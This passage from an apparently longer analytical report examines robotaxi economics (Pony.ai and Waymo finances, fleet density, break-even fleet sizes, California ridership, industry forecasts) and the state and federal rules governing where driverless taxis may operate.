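| Revenue from all businesses | 44.6 |
| Gross profit | 7.9 |
| Research and development | 60.1 |
| Selling and administration | 16.6 |
| Operating loss | 68.7 |
| Net loss | 136.3 |

The net loss more than doubled from a year earlier, but roughly $77 million of it came from a fall in the value of securities that Pony.ai holds. The operating loss, which excludes that fall, is a better measure of the business, and it barely changed while revenue grew by 75%. For every dollar of revenue, Pony.ai lost $2.74 on its operations in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.54 a year later. This is progress, but it comes from holding research spending steady, not yet from large profits on its cars.

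To cover its operating loss, Pony.ai would need each of its 2,768 cars to earn about 1,800 yuan more a day, over five times what a car took in fares in Shenzhen. With a larger fleet, each car could earn less. If each earned 66 yuan a day above its own costs, as the brokerage estimates Apollo Go's seventh-generation car does, Pony.ai would need around 76,000 cars to cover the loss. Its target for the end of 2026 is 3,500. Higher fares abroad would greatly reduce the number needed, and the company says it is concentrating on markets with such fares, including London and Manchester.

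Pony.ai used $78 million in cash during the quarter and had about $1.15 billion left, enough for more than three and a half years at the same rate. WeRide is in a similar position. Its revenue rose 88% to 322 million yuan in the same quarter, but it is still losing money, according to 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). A company's losses can also grow after it announces that a car breaks even. In the year Pony.ai first claimed this, its adjusted net loss was 1.2 billion yuan, over 30% more than in 2024, as Caixin Global (2026) reported.

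Waymo's results are harder to determine because Alphabet reports them as part of Other Bets, a group of businesses that also sells internet service. Hong reports that Other Bets had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Waymo's revenue that quarter was therefore at most $372 million, and its loss was most likely no more than $2.05 billion.

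The group's revenue rose by 8%, or about $28 million, over the year. Waymo gave about 1.4 million more rides in California than in the same quarter of 2025. At $20 each, those rides alone would account for the whole increase, but Waymo's rides in other states grew too. Either another business in the group shrank, or Waymo earned less than $20 a ride on average, perhaps because of discounts or because it shares the fares in Austin and Atlanta with Uber. If the average is well below $20, the Californian car's surplus is smaller than the example suggests.

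If the example is right, though, each car earns $252 a day above its own costs, or about $92,000 a year. Waymo would then need roughly 89,000 more cars to cover the loss of Other Bets, assuming the whole loss belonged to Waymo and stayed the same. It reportedly wants 20,000 cars in total by the end of 2027. Waymo could break even with fewer cars by spending less on research and new cities, but for now it is spending more. Much of its current spending is meant to earn money later in places where it has not yet carried passengers.

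Waymo also has to pay interest on borrowed money, which the calculation for one car leaves out. In October 2026 it took out its first loan, of $5 billion, from a group of lenders led by PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. At an interest rate of 8% (an invented figure), it would pay $400 million a year. That is about $274 per car per day for a fleet of 4,000, which is more than the whole surplus in the example, and $55 for a fleet of 20,000. The loan makes sense only if the fleet grows several times over.

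Growth will probably also lower fares, since Waymo would have to attract people who won't pay $20. At $10 a ride and 21 rides a day, each car's daily surplus falls from $252 to $42, and the number of additional cars needed to cover the loss rises to more than 500,000. The low fares that could change how Americans travel would therefore make it much harder to pay for the research, unless the cars also become far cheaper or busier.

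Pony.ai is trying to avoid part of this problem by selling cars to taxi companies and other partners, which then pay to use its software. The partners take on the depreciation and the risk of too few riders. If they ordered more cars, that would be stronger evidence that the cars are profitable than anything Pony.ai has announced so far, because they would be spending their own money after seeing the real costs.

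## Which cities can support a fleet, and how analysts forecast expansion

A city is a good market for robotaxis if its riders are close enough together that a car is usually nearby, and numerous enough to cover the cost of launching there. An American city probably needs fewer than 100 busy cars to cover that cost at today's fares, and would need about 500 if fares halved. Analysts' forecasts for 2035 range from 700,000 robotaxis worldwide to several million, and depend heavily on how fast companies can add cars in each city.

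### The distance to the nearest car

If *n* idle cars are spread at random over an area *A*, the chance that none is within distance *r* of a rider is e^(−π*r*²*n*/*A*). Integrating this chance over all *r* gives the average distance to the nearest car, ½√(*A*/*n*).

The table applies this formula to four of Waymo's markets, using its fleets and service areas on 1 September 2026. It assumes that 30% of the cars are idle at any moment, that the driving distance is about a quarter longer than the straight-line distance, and that cars average 15 mph.

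| City | Cars | Square miles | Idle cars | Straight-line distance to the nearest | Drive to the rider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 900 | 120 | 270 | 0.33 miles | 1.7 minutes |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1,200 | 330 | 360 | 0.48 miles | 2.4 minutes |
| Phoenix | 500 | 350 | 150 | 0.76 miles | 3.8 minutes |
| Houston | 50 | 50 | 15 | 0.91 miles | 4.6 minutes |

Because of the square root, an operator has to quadruple its idle cars to halve the distance. To match Los Angeles, Houston would need about 375 cars instead of 50, and enough riders to keep them busy.

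Because pickup times grow with the square root of the area per vehicle, a company can also widen its service area without making riders wait much longer. Between September and the end of October, Waymo's total service area grew by about 17% and its fleet by only about 5%. That lengthens the average wait for a pickup by roughly 5%, which few riders would notice.

For the operator, a long pickup mostly wastes time. Each ride in Houston takes about three more minutes and 0.7 more miles of empty driving than one in Los Angeles. The extra distance costs only about 25 cents per ride, but at 21 rides a day the car loses about an hour.

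Real waits are longer than the formula suggests, because idle cars cluster and few cars are idle at rush hour. If the idle share in Los Angeles fell from 30% to 5%, the nearest car would be 0.8 miles away, almost as far as in Houston. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 79 test rides in four large Chinese cities for *Robotaxi on the Road*, a report by the consultancy BCG, and found an average wait of about 11 minutes. At 15 mph, that wait corresponds to one idle car for every 19 square miles.

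In California's data, density appears to reduce only part of the empty driving. According to *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, a study of the state's filings, the share of miles that cars drive to pickups fell slowly and steadily, probably because the fleet and ridership grew. The share driven with a passenger aboard rose from 36% in the first month of commercial service but levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it fell to 52%, and each ride came with about 3.9 empty miles. On the assumptions in the table, the drive from the nearest idle car explains only about half a mile of that. Most of the rest must come from cars repositioning, going to depots or answering calls from further away, and a denser fleet does not automatically reduce those miles.

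### How many cars pay for a launch

Before its first paid ride in a city, an operator must pay for maps, software, connectivity and a depot. *Here at Last*, another BCG publication (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026), estimates this entry cost at $15 million to $30 million for a new American city and forecasts that it will fall by about half over the next decade.

If a city has fixed costs of *F* a year and each car earns *m* a year above its own costs, the city breaks even with *F*/*m* cars. The middle of BCG's range, $22.5 million, comes to $4.5 million a year over five years. Adding $3 million a year (an invented figure) for local managers, map updates and other costs that do not depend on the number of cars brings *F* to $7.5 million. A car that earns $252 a day above its own costs, like the Californian car in the unit economics example, contributes about $92,000 a year, so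 the city needs about 82 cars to break even. At the two ends of BCG's range, it needs 65 or 98.

The result is much more sensitive to fares and ridership than to the entry cost.

| Fare | Rides per car per day | Annual margin per car | Cars needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 21 | $92,000 | 82 |
| $20 | 12 | $35,000 | 216 |
| $10 | 21 | $15,000 | 489 |
| $10 | 12 | Loss | No fleet is large enough |

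In September Waymo had at least 100 cars in each of eight cities, so those cities would pass the first test if their cars were as busy as California's. Houston, with just over 50, probably would not pass yet. Only the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix had enough cars to break even at a $10 fare.

In BCG's own estimate, Hagenmaier and colleagues put initial running costs at $5 to $10 per kilometre, or $34 to $68 for an average Californian ride, compared with only about $8 a ride for the car in the example. Fleet size could explain most of the difference. The $7.5 million of fixed costs adds about $7 to each paid kilometre with 20 cars, bringing the total to about $8 per kilometre, but less than 50 cents with 300 cars. An operator in a new city therefore loses money on every ride at first, even if each car would be profitable in a larger fleet.

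A fleet of 82 busy cars needs about 1,700 rides a day, which limits the cities that can support one. Americans take roughly one ride-hailing trip per 40 people per day, but ridership is concentrated in nine large metropolitan areas, and people elsewhere take about 40% as many trips as the national average. Outside those nine areas, a robotaxi company that carried 10% of ride-hailing trips would need about 1.8 million people in its service area. BCG expects robotaxis eventually to replace 55% to 85% of taxi and ride-hailing trips in economically developed cities. A company that carried 70% of trips would need about 260,000 people.

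A city of half a million is a poor market for a newcomer that shares riders with Uber, but could be a good one for an operator that replaces most of Uber's drivers. A town of 30,000 would produce about 290 ride-hailing trips a day in total, enough for 14 cars. It could probably have robotaxis only if a nearby city paid for the depot and staff, or if fares fell so far that people took many more rides. These estimates use pre-pandemic ride-hailing data, so they are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

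Covering the cost of a launch is also much easier than making the company profitable. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles, probably in 10 to 15 cities, to break even on its operations, or between 1,000 and 2,000 per city. Only the Bay Area had reached that range by September.

### Choosing the streets

An operator also has to decide which streets to open within a city. Li and Zardini (2026), in *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, turn this decision into an optimisation problem. The two MIT researchers represent the city as a network of street segments. For each segment *e*, the operator chooses whether to open it (*x*ₑ = 1) or not (*x*ₑ = 0), and how many passengers to carry along it (*y*ₑ). If each passenger on the segment brings a profit of βₑ, the operator maximises the total, Σβₑ*y*ₑ, within three limits:

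- Σ*b*ₑ*x*ₑ ≤ *B*. Opening a segment costs *b*ₑ, and the operator has a budget of *B*.
- Σ*T*ₑ*y*ₑ ≤ *R*. Carrying a passenger along a segment takes time *T*ₑ, and the fleet has *R* vehicle-hours to spend.
- *y*ₑ ≤ *c*ₑ*x*ₑ. A closed segment carries nobody, and an open one carries no more than its capacity, *c*ₑ.

Each route must also get the passenger to the destination within a maximum time. A city has too many possible routes to list, so the program starts with a few, finds the best plan using those, and searches for a missing route that would raise profit. It adds any it finds and repeats until none is left.

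Li and Zardini tested the model on taxi trips within Manhattan in May 2024, about 200,000 a day. They allowed $600,000 for opening streets and 16,000 vehicle-hours a day, roughly what 2,700 cars would provide if each carried passengers for six hours. The best plan left out many local streets and concentrated on busy corridors. They solved the problem separately for each of the 31 days, and over 90% of the street segments chosen at least once were chosen on more than 25 days.

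This stability suggests an operator could choose its streets once and keep them for a while. But it comes partly from the data, which give each trip's start and end only as one of 63 zones. The researchers moved every trip in a zone to a single point near its centre, so the same routes between these points were likely to be chosen every day. Real riders want to go to particular addresses, including some on streets the plan leaves out.

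More usefully, Li and Zardini found that a bigger street budget hardly raised profit when the operator had few vehicle-hours, and that extra vehicles hardly helped when few streets were open. When the operator had plenty of both, road capacity became the limit. They also capped the total number of left turns, which are a common cause of crashes at intersections. A tight cap sharply reduced profit and the number of passengers served, while a looser one reduced them only slightly.

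The model leaves out empty driving between rides, passengers' waiting times and changes over the day. It therefore misses the benefit of having idle cars close to riders and overestimates how much service 16,000 vehicle-hours can provide. It also assumes that each street needs its own spending. Waymo's cars need a map and validation rather than roadside equipment, so adding a side street probably costs the company little. Waymo is likely to be limited more by its cars' available hours than by spending on streets.

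### Is California already saturated?

California is the best place to check whether demand runs out, because Waymo has offered paid rides there since 2023 and the state publishes ride totals. The Driverless Digest, an industry newsletter, tracked those totals through 2026 in four analyses. According to Hubbard's summary of the first three, growth slowed in the first quarter, and Matthew Raifman then argued that ridership was leveling off, but not simply because of weak demand. The third analysis found that rides fell in May and June and suggested the freeway halt as a cause. It proposed checking the next data to see whether rides rebounded and whether the average ride lengthened again.

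Rides rose to a record in September, and the average ride lengthened from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third. The table lists the number of rides alongside the main limits on what Waymo could offer.

| Period | Rides per week | Limits on the service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | About 240,000 | No freeway trips for the public |
| April 2026 | 330,000 | Wider area awaiting approval |
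| June 2026 | 315,000 | No freeways; wider area awaiting approval; no fares in the new Ojai |
| July and August 2026 | 288,000 | Freeways returning from the end of July; wider area and Ojai fares approved on 14 August |
| September 2026 | 357,000 | Freeway access still returning gradually |

Waymo applied in January to carry passengers across a wider area and in its new car, the Ojai. The letter of approval from California's Public Utilities Commission, CPUC (2026), took effect on 14 August. Until then, the company could give rides in the Ojai but not charge for them (Ars Technica, *Free Waymo rides in California?*, 2026), so it had little reason to put many of the cars on the road in the state.

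The case for saturation is that the fleet kept growing over the summer while rides fell, and miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in a single quarter. If riders had been waiting for every available car, the extra cars should have produced more rides. Growth has also slowed over a longer period. Donnelly, in *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*, reports that monthly rides rose by about 182% in the year to September 2025. They rose by 50% in the following year, and the absolute gain shrank from roughly 650,000 monthly rides to 510,000.

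But Waymo still has only a small part of the market. Donnelly, citing the state regulator, puts Uber and Lyft's Californian trips at 25 to 27 million a month. Waymo's 1.53 million rides in September were therefore between 5% and 6% of the three companies' total, slightly more than one would expect from national averages. If robotaxis reached BCG's lower figure of 55%, they would carry about ten times as many people in the state as they do now.

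Prices also suggest that demand for Waymo rides still exceeds supply. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, reported that in June 2025 riders were willing to pay over $10 more for a driverless ride than for an Uber or Lyft at peak times. That figure predates the slowdown, and Waymo's average price premium has since shrunk.

Both explanations could be right at different hours. A fleet large enough for Friday evening has many idle cars on Tuesday morning, so a company can be short of cars at one time and have too many at another. Waymo could fill some of the idle cars by charging less at quiet times, since an extra ride costs it only about $2.50. Even if few people want a $20 ride then, more might take one at $10.

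The summer dip is therefore better evidence of limits on the service than of saturation. Rides rose by 24% in September, soon after Waymo regained some freeway access and received permission for the wider area. A saturated market would not have recovered so quickly, although the end of the summer holidays may have helped. The slower growth since the spring is stronger evidence of saturation, because rides in September were only 8% above April's even though the fleet was larger.

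Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide again in November (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), which will make the next figures harder to interpret. September's record was set with some freeway access, so it doesn't show how much demand the service can attract now.

### Why BCG expects evolution

Hagenmaier and colleagues expect adoption to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", even though they think the technology works. They give four main reasons: entering a city is slow and expensive, fleets grow slowly after launch, many people are reluctant to ride, and only some cities suit the business.

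Their first reason is that starting a commercial service in an American city can take up to two years. Waymo has recently done it in about a year or less in Dallas, Tampa and Denver, so this obstacle is shrinking. A company with enough money can also prepare many cities at once.

Slow growth after launch is a better reason. BCG says operators add only 250 to 300 cars a year in each city, and Waymo's fleets have grown at roughly that pace. After public or paid rides began, Los Angeles gained about 300 cars a year, the Bay Area nearly 400, Austin 200 and Atlanta about 170. Miami's fleet reached 200 cars in about eight months, a pace of 300 a year.

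The estimates of area are less reliable. BCG expects an operator to aim for about 20% of a typical spread-out urban region, and to need at least three years to cover a third of that. Waymo's coverage in Los Angeles matches this closely. After three years of public rides, it served 7% of the region's built-up land, about a third of 20%. But in the Bay Area it covered 41% in about the same time. BCG's article is also inconsistent about the later stages. Its summary gives four to six years to cover an entire service area, while the main text gives six to ten years to cover 80% of one.

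Riders' reluctance seems the weakest reason, at least for now. In BCG's survey of more than 9,000 people, only 30% to 35% of Americans and Europeans were willing to use a robotaxi, compared with about 60% in China. But robotaxis account for about 1% of American ride-hailing trips, so an operator could grow many times over before it ran out of willing passengers. BCG also expects about 60% of Americans to be willing by around 2030.

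BCG says robotaxis suit large, rich cities with high wages, clear rules, good weather and simple streets. Operators save more by removing the driver where wages are high, and BCG thinks poorer countries may have to wait until after 2040. Waymo's early start in San Francisco suggests that simple streets matter less than the other conditions.

BCG also expects people to keep their private cars, especially for trips with several stops and in cities where parking is cheap. It warns that protests by drivers could bring stricter rules, and that one serious crash could delay expansion for years. Cruise's collapse is an example of the second risk.

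### What the forecasts assume

In BCG's base scenario, there are about 350,000 robotaxis in the United States by 2035, 850,000 in China and 120,000 in Europe. The full range is 700,000 to 3 million worldwide. (The 350,000 that Planning Magazine quotes is probably the American part of this forecast.)

To reach BCG's American forecast of 350,000 cars, companies would have to expand faster than the slow pace BCG describes. A city that adds 300 cars a year would gain 2,700 in nine years, and it would take 130 such cities to reach 350,000. If only 50 cities have large fleets, each would have to add nearly 800 cars a year. BCG does expect expansion to speed up, so its forecast is consistent with its description of the current pace, but it is a good deal more ambitious than the word "evolutionary" suggests.

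Three months later, BCG published an estimate by Wang and colleagues that robotaxis could make up 42% of China's shared fleet by 2035, or 3.7 million vehicles, in a market worth $117 billion. They call robotaxis "a revolutionary technology and operational model". Their figure is more than four times January's 850,000, mainly because it counts only potential demand and does not account for regulation or how quickly companies can supply cars.

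The demand estimate depends partly on a survey of 462 people, more than half of them early adopters. Among the 210 newer riders, 51% preferred a driverless car after trying one. Depending on the city, they said they would replace 59% to 76% of their ride-hailing trips with the robotaxis available at the time. People often overstate how much they will use a new service, and these respondents had all agreed to try it. The market value also implies revenue of about 610 yuan per car per day, 80% more than Pony.ai's cars earned in Shenzhen in February.

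Other firms forecast revenue, which is harder to compare. McKinsey, another consultancy, puts the market at up to $430 billion in 2035. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, forecast in 2025 that the United States would have about 35,000 robotaxis in 2030, with annual revenue of $7 billion, and that the Chinese market would reach $47 billion in 2035. Dashes in the table mark assumptions that cannot be determined from the headline figures.

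| Forecast | Result | Cities | Cost or revenue | Regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCG, worldwide (January 2026) | 700,000 to 3 million vehicles in 2035 | Mostly large, high-wage cities for at least a decade | US cost falls to about $0.80 per km | Slow approvals; possible limits on fleets |
| BCG, China (April 2026) | 3.7 million vehicles and $117 billion in 2035 | 42% of the national shared fleet | Revenue per car rises | Ignored |
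| McKinsey | Up to $430 billion in 2035 | – | – | – |
| Goldman Sachs, United States (2025) | 35,000 vehicles and $7 billion in 2030 | About 8% of US ride-hailing | About $200,000 of revenue per car per year | – |
| Goldman Sachs, China (2025) | 500,000 vehicles in 2030; $47 billion in 2035 | More than 10 by 2030 | – | – |

A large revenue forecast could describe a fairly small, expensive service or a cheap one that many more people use. At $20 a ride, a car as busy as Waymo's in California takes in about $153,000 a year, so McKinsey's forecast of $430 billion would require 2.8 million such cars. At the $0.80 per kilometre that BCG expects for American fares at full scale, the same car would take in about $42,000, and the same revenue would require over 10 million.

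All three firms have some financial interest in the industry's growth. BCG and McKinsey sell advice to companies that might enter the business, and BCG's January article ends with recommendations for operators, carmakers, suppliers and governments. Goldman Sachs earns fees when companies raise money, and it helped handle Pony.ai's American share listing in 2024. These interests are a reason to discount the firms' highest figures. BCG's account of the obstacles is more credible, because it gives potential clients reasons to hold back and because Waymo's record supports BCG's figure for fleet growth.

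BCG and Goldman Sachs use different methods, but their forecasts for the United States roughly agree. The country has about 4,700 driverless taxis now, counting Waymo's and an estimate of Tesla's. To reach BCG's forecast of 350,000 by the end of 2035, the fleet would have to grow by about 60% a year. At that rate, it would reach only about 7,600 at the end of 2027 and around 32,000 in 2030, close to Goldman's forecast of 35,000. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, and even half that number would put it ahead of the pace implied by both forecasts.

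## Where the law lets driverless taxis operate

BCG's largest forecast for China leaves out regulation, but in the United States the law already explains some important gaps in where robotaxis operate, though not most of them. In March 2026, Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* reported that about half the states permit driverless cars. Waymo carries riders in only eight, so in perhaps 17 others it is limited by money, cars and validation, not by law. But the law does block driverless taxis in New York City, which provides roughly 8% of American ride-hailing trips, so it closes off a much larger share of the market than of the territory.

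### Permissive states and California

In Arizona, a company sends the state a written statement that its cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if something fails, along with a plan for dealing with the police. Florida's 2019 law requires insurance but no special permit. Florida and Texas bar cities from adding their own rules for driverless cars.

Texas has recently become somewhat stricter. A new law requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless cars commercially (ABC13 Houston, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, June 2026). Companies still vouch for their own cars, but the state can withdraw the authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

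California reviews more before a launch and divides the work between two agencies. The DMV decides whether the cars can drive on public roads. It approves the ODD, and a company that wants to expand its territory has to apply again. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company can carry passengers and charge them. It reviews a passenger safety plan, which covers, for example, how riders find the right car, what happens if a hostile person approaches it, and whether blind riders can use the service.

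California's extra review takes time. Waymo took about eight months to go from its first tests to its first public riders in Dallas and Houston, but more than a year and a half in San Diego. There is no clear evidence that the review makes Californian cars drive more safely. Waymo's injury-crash rates are higher in San Francisco and Los Angeles than in Austin, though this is probably due more to differences in the streets than to the rules.

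California's rules have two clearer benefits. Companies' filings there provide most of the reliable data on rides, empty miles and remote assistance. The rules also let the DMV act quickly, and its freeway ban in November led Waymo to stop freeway rides in the permissive states too.

### Waymo's request of 28 January 2026

Waymo's latest Californian expansion shows how the two agencies act one after the other. The dates in the table come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

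| What Waymo wanted to add | DMV approval | Request to the Commission | Commission approval | Days from request to approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First driverless service with fares, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | – | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
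| San José and nearby areas | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| San Diego, Sacramento and other areas, and the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The commissioners vote on a company's first request. Staff handle later ones and check only whether the updated safety plan meets the Commission's existing rules.

Waymo's January request drew two protests and 29 supportive responses, including from Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California. San Diego's public transport agency filed one protest because it feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, as Waymo's cars had blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut. The agency, which also regulates taxis, argued that Waymo would harm them and that cities should have a say. The agency's taxi committee filed the other protest, which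 warned of lost jobs and said that taxis faced closer local oversight than Waymo would.

Staff rejected both protests without deciding whether the fears were justified. Under the Commission's procedure, protesters can point out an error or a breach of the rules, but they can't reopen a policy the commissioners have settled. Staff referred competition and local control to a separate rulemaking, and left driving safety to the DMV.

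On 1 May staff asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered two weeks later. The Commission lists no steps between 24 February and 1 May, or between 28 May and 14 August, and these two gaps account for 144 of the 198 days. Waymo caused some of the delay itself by waiting 68 days after the DMV's approval to apply to the Commission. It had waited eight and nine days for the two earlier expansions.

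The approval took about four times as long as the Commission's approvals of the two earlier expansions, though *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, a column from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it fairly rapid by the state's standards.

### What the delay prevented

The approval added 12 counties, bringing the total to 18, where most Californians live. The wait for approval was clearly holding Waymo back in San Diego, where the first public riders boarded 18 days after it came. Sacramento was approved the same day but still had no public service at the end of October, so the obstacle there is now Waymo's own readiness or priorities.

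The delay also kept Waymo from charging for rides in the Ojai, which began picking up passengers in California in June, as Ars Technica reported. An Ojai as busy as Waymo's other cars would have given away about $420 worth of rides a day, assuming $20 a ride, and cost perhaps $168 a day to run. Rides were free for about two months, and each Ojai that Waymo added in the state increased its losses.

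### New York's withdrawn proposal

New York still requires a human operator behind the wheel. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes an exception that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed early in 2026. Municipalities such as Buffalo and Albany could have opted in to driverless pilots, and each company would have paid $1 million to take part. Hochul dropped the plan in February, before legislators formally considered it, citing opposition from "stakeholders, including in the legislature".

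The proposal covered only the parts of the state outside New York City, according to IT之家's *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Even if it had passed, the city, which is the country's largest ride-hailing market, would have stayed closed to driverless taxis. Waymo's permit for supervised testing there then expired at the end of March, and in September no company was approved to run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

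Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, mostly blames the taxi lobby. Jefferson describes a broader alliance of labour unions, safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild. Uber backs the guild, which opposes robotaxis in New York, but also sends riders to Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. Two legislators also introduced a bill to ban robotaxis outright.

Waymo spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in New York State in the first half of the year, which is little by the state's standards. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that one Uber-backed group spent $12.7 million on a campaign about insurance over the same months. In September, Waymo began funding a new coalition, A Better Road Forward, whose advisers include a former head of the state's motor vehicle department. One of his tasks is to talk to the unions, so the company evidently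 expects another attempt.

New York's permit rule also depends on what a company calls its system, so a company can avoid the permit by describing its software as driver assistance. Tesla has been driving Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels around the city, with a person in the driver's seat. *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that, according to the city's transport department, Tesla needs no permit because it is testing a "supervised" system rather than an autonomous one. Waymo needed city and state approval for tests that also had a person at the wheel.

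### Washington and other cities that have held back

The table gives the latest known outcome in each place.

| Place | Proposal | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York State | Driverless pilots outside New York City | Governor withdrew it in February 2026 |
| Washington, D.C. | Allow driverless taxis | Council committee rejected it on 12 November |
| Illinois | Pilot with a limited number of cars | Still in a House committee on 16 November |
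| Minneapolis | Require a person in every autonomous vehicle | Mayor vetoed it; council failed to override him on 15 October |
| Boston and Seattle | Ban autonomous vehicles | Proposed by March; it is unclear whether either council has voted |

Washington is the clearest case of law, rather than technology, keeping robotaxis out. It gets far less snow than Denver, and Waymo had planned to open there in 2026. In October Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember and then the presumptive next mayor, called rushing to legalise autonomous vehicles "irresponsible" because of the jobs at risk (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). The committee vote followed four weeks later (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

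In northern cities, it is harder to tell whether law or weather is keeping driverless taxis off the road. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that people have been driving Waymo's cars around Chicago since February to map the streets, recently using Ojai vehicles that the company is preparing for winter. Even if Illinois passed its stalled autonomous-vehicle bill, Waymo would still need to show that it can run a service there in January.

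Opponents of driverless taxis in Minneapolis lost, at least for now, when an attempt to override a veto failed, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026). Some council members had wanted a human monitor in the driver's seat, citing safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Drivers' unions made the same two arguments in Cambridge, next to Boston, in late October, according to Petersen's *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (2026).

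### How many jobs a robotaxi replaces

The public seems to worry more about jobs than about safety. In a survey by the University of California, San Diego, 85% of respondents said driverless cars would put ride-hailing and delivery drivers out of work, Axios reported. The service workers' union SEIU, which is organising drivers in Illinois, estimates that each autonomous vehicle replaces about four jobs.

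That figure is plausible for part-time work. Each of Waymo's cars in California gave about 166 rides a week in September. If a driver completes two rides an hour (an invented but reasonable rate), one robotaxi does the work of about two people driving 40 hours a week, or four driving 20. On the assumptions in the unit economics example, charging, cleaning and remote assistance would create about 11 hours of work a week per car, or roughly a quarter of a full-time job. A fleet large enough to need the "hundreds" of full-time workers Waymo promises Illinois would displace several times as many drivers if its rides replaced theirs.

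The jobs argument is right about what would happen, but it is a weaker reason for a ban. It would apply equally to any technology that lets fewer people do the same work, and a ban denies the service to people who benefit from it. Jefferson cites Rodney Stanford, from the New York branch of the American Council of the Blind, who says that some drivers refuse blind passengers with service dogs. Instead of banning robotaxis, a city could limit how quickly the fleet grows, or charge a fee per ride and spend it on the drivers who lose work.

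Lawyers who profit from crashes have an interest in resisting safer cars, but unions, drivers and local politicians are much more prominent in the disputes in New York, Washington and Minneapolis. *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) instead calls these lawyers the biggest obstacle to safer cars.

### State rules or a veto for each city

Waymo and the California Commission argue that letting each municipality refuse robotaxis would create a patchwork of local rules. Simple arithmetic supports them, because a robotaxi can serve a trip only if it is allowed to operate at both ends. If towns with 20% of a region's trip ends opted out, and the two ends of each trip were independent, robotaxis could serve 36% fewer trips. A bill to let Californian cities regulate robotaxis individually failed in 2024.

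But local agencies have to deal with breakdowns. If a stalled robotaxi blocks a trolley line, San Diego's transport agency has to deal with the stranded passengers, though it has no power over where the cars go. Chicago's Active Transportation Alliance, which promotes walking, cycling and transit, thinks robotaxis could help on the South and West sides, where trains and buses are scarce. It still wants cities to have some control, partly because it expects more traffic. Letting cities manage kerbs, emergency procedures and fees, but not exclude the service, would answer most of San Diego's complaint without dividing up the area where robotaxis can operate.

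### Federal rules for cars without steering wheels

States decide whether a car may drive itself on their roads, but the federal government sets standards for the vehicle. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet these standards, and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, can investigate afterwards. Several of the standards were written for cars with a human driver. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. Waymo avoids this problem by using cars with ordinary controls.

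A company whose vehicle doesn't meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox received one in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla certified the Cybercab itself. On 3 September, the day the first Cybercabs began carrying passengers in Austin, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

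NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened the inquiry, asks how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards are "inapplicable" to its car. Tesla could argue, for instance, that a rule about a driver's brake pedal does not apply to a car without a driver. The counterargument is that a company could then avoid a safety requirement by removing the part it covers.

NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. Tesla has answered them, but the public version of its reply contains no information, so outsiders can't judge its case (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). The inquiry hasn't stopped Tesla from taking the Cybercab to more cities or offering it to private buyers.

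Tesla's factory can build over 125,000 Cybercabs a year, so an exemption for 2,500 would cover about 2% of its capacity. The same limit is generous for Zoox, which has a small fleet.

New federal standards could make the dispute irrelevant. NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings over the past year, on subjects including brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, but the existing standards remain in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. These requirements would affect every operator, and they could reduce what California's DMV can demand, because federal vehicle standards override different state standards on the same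 aspect of performance.

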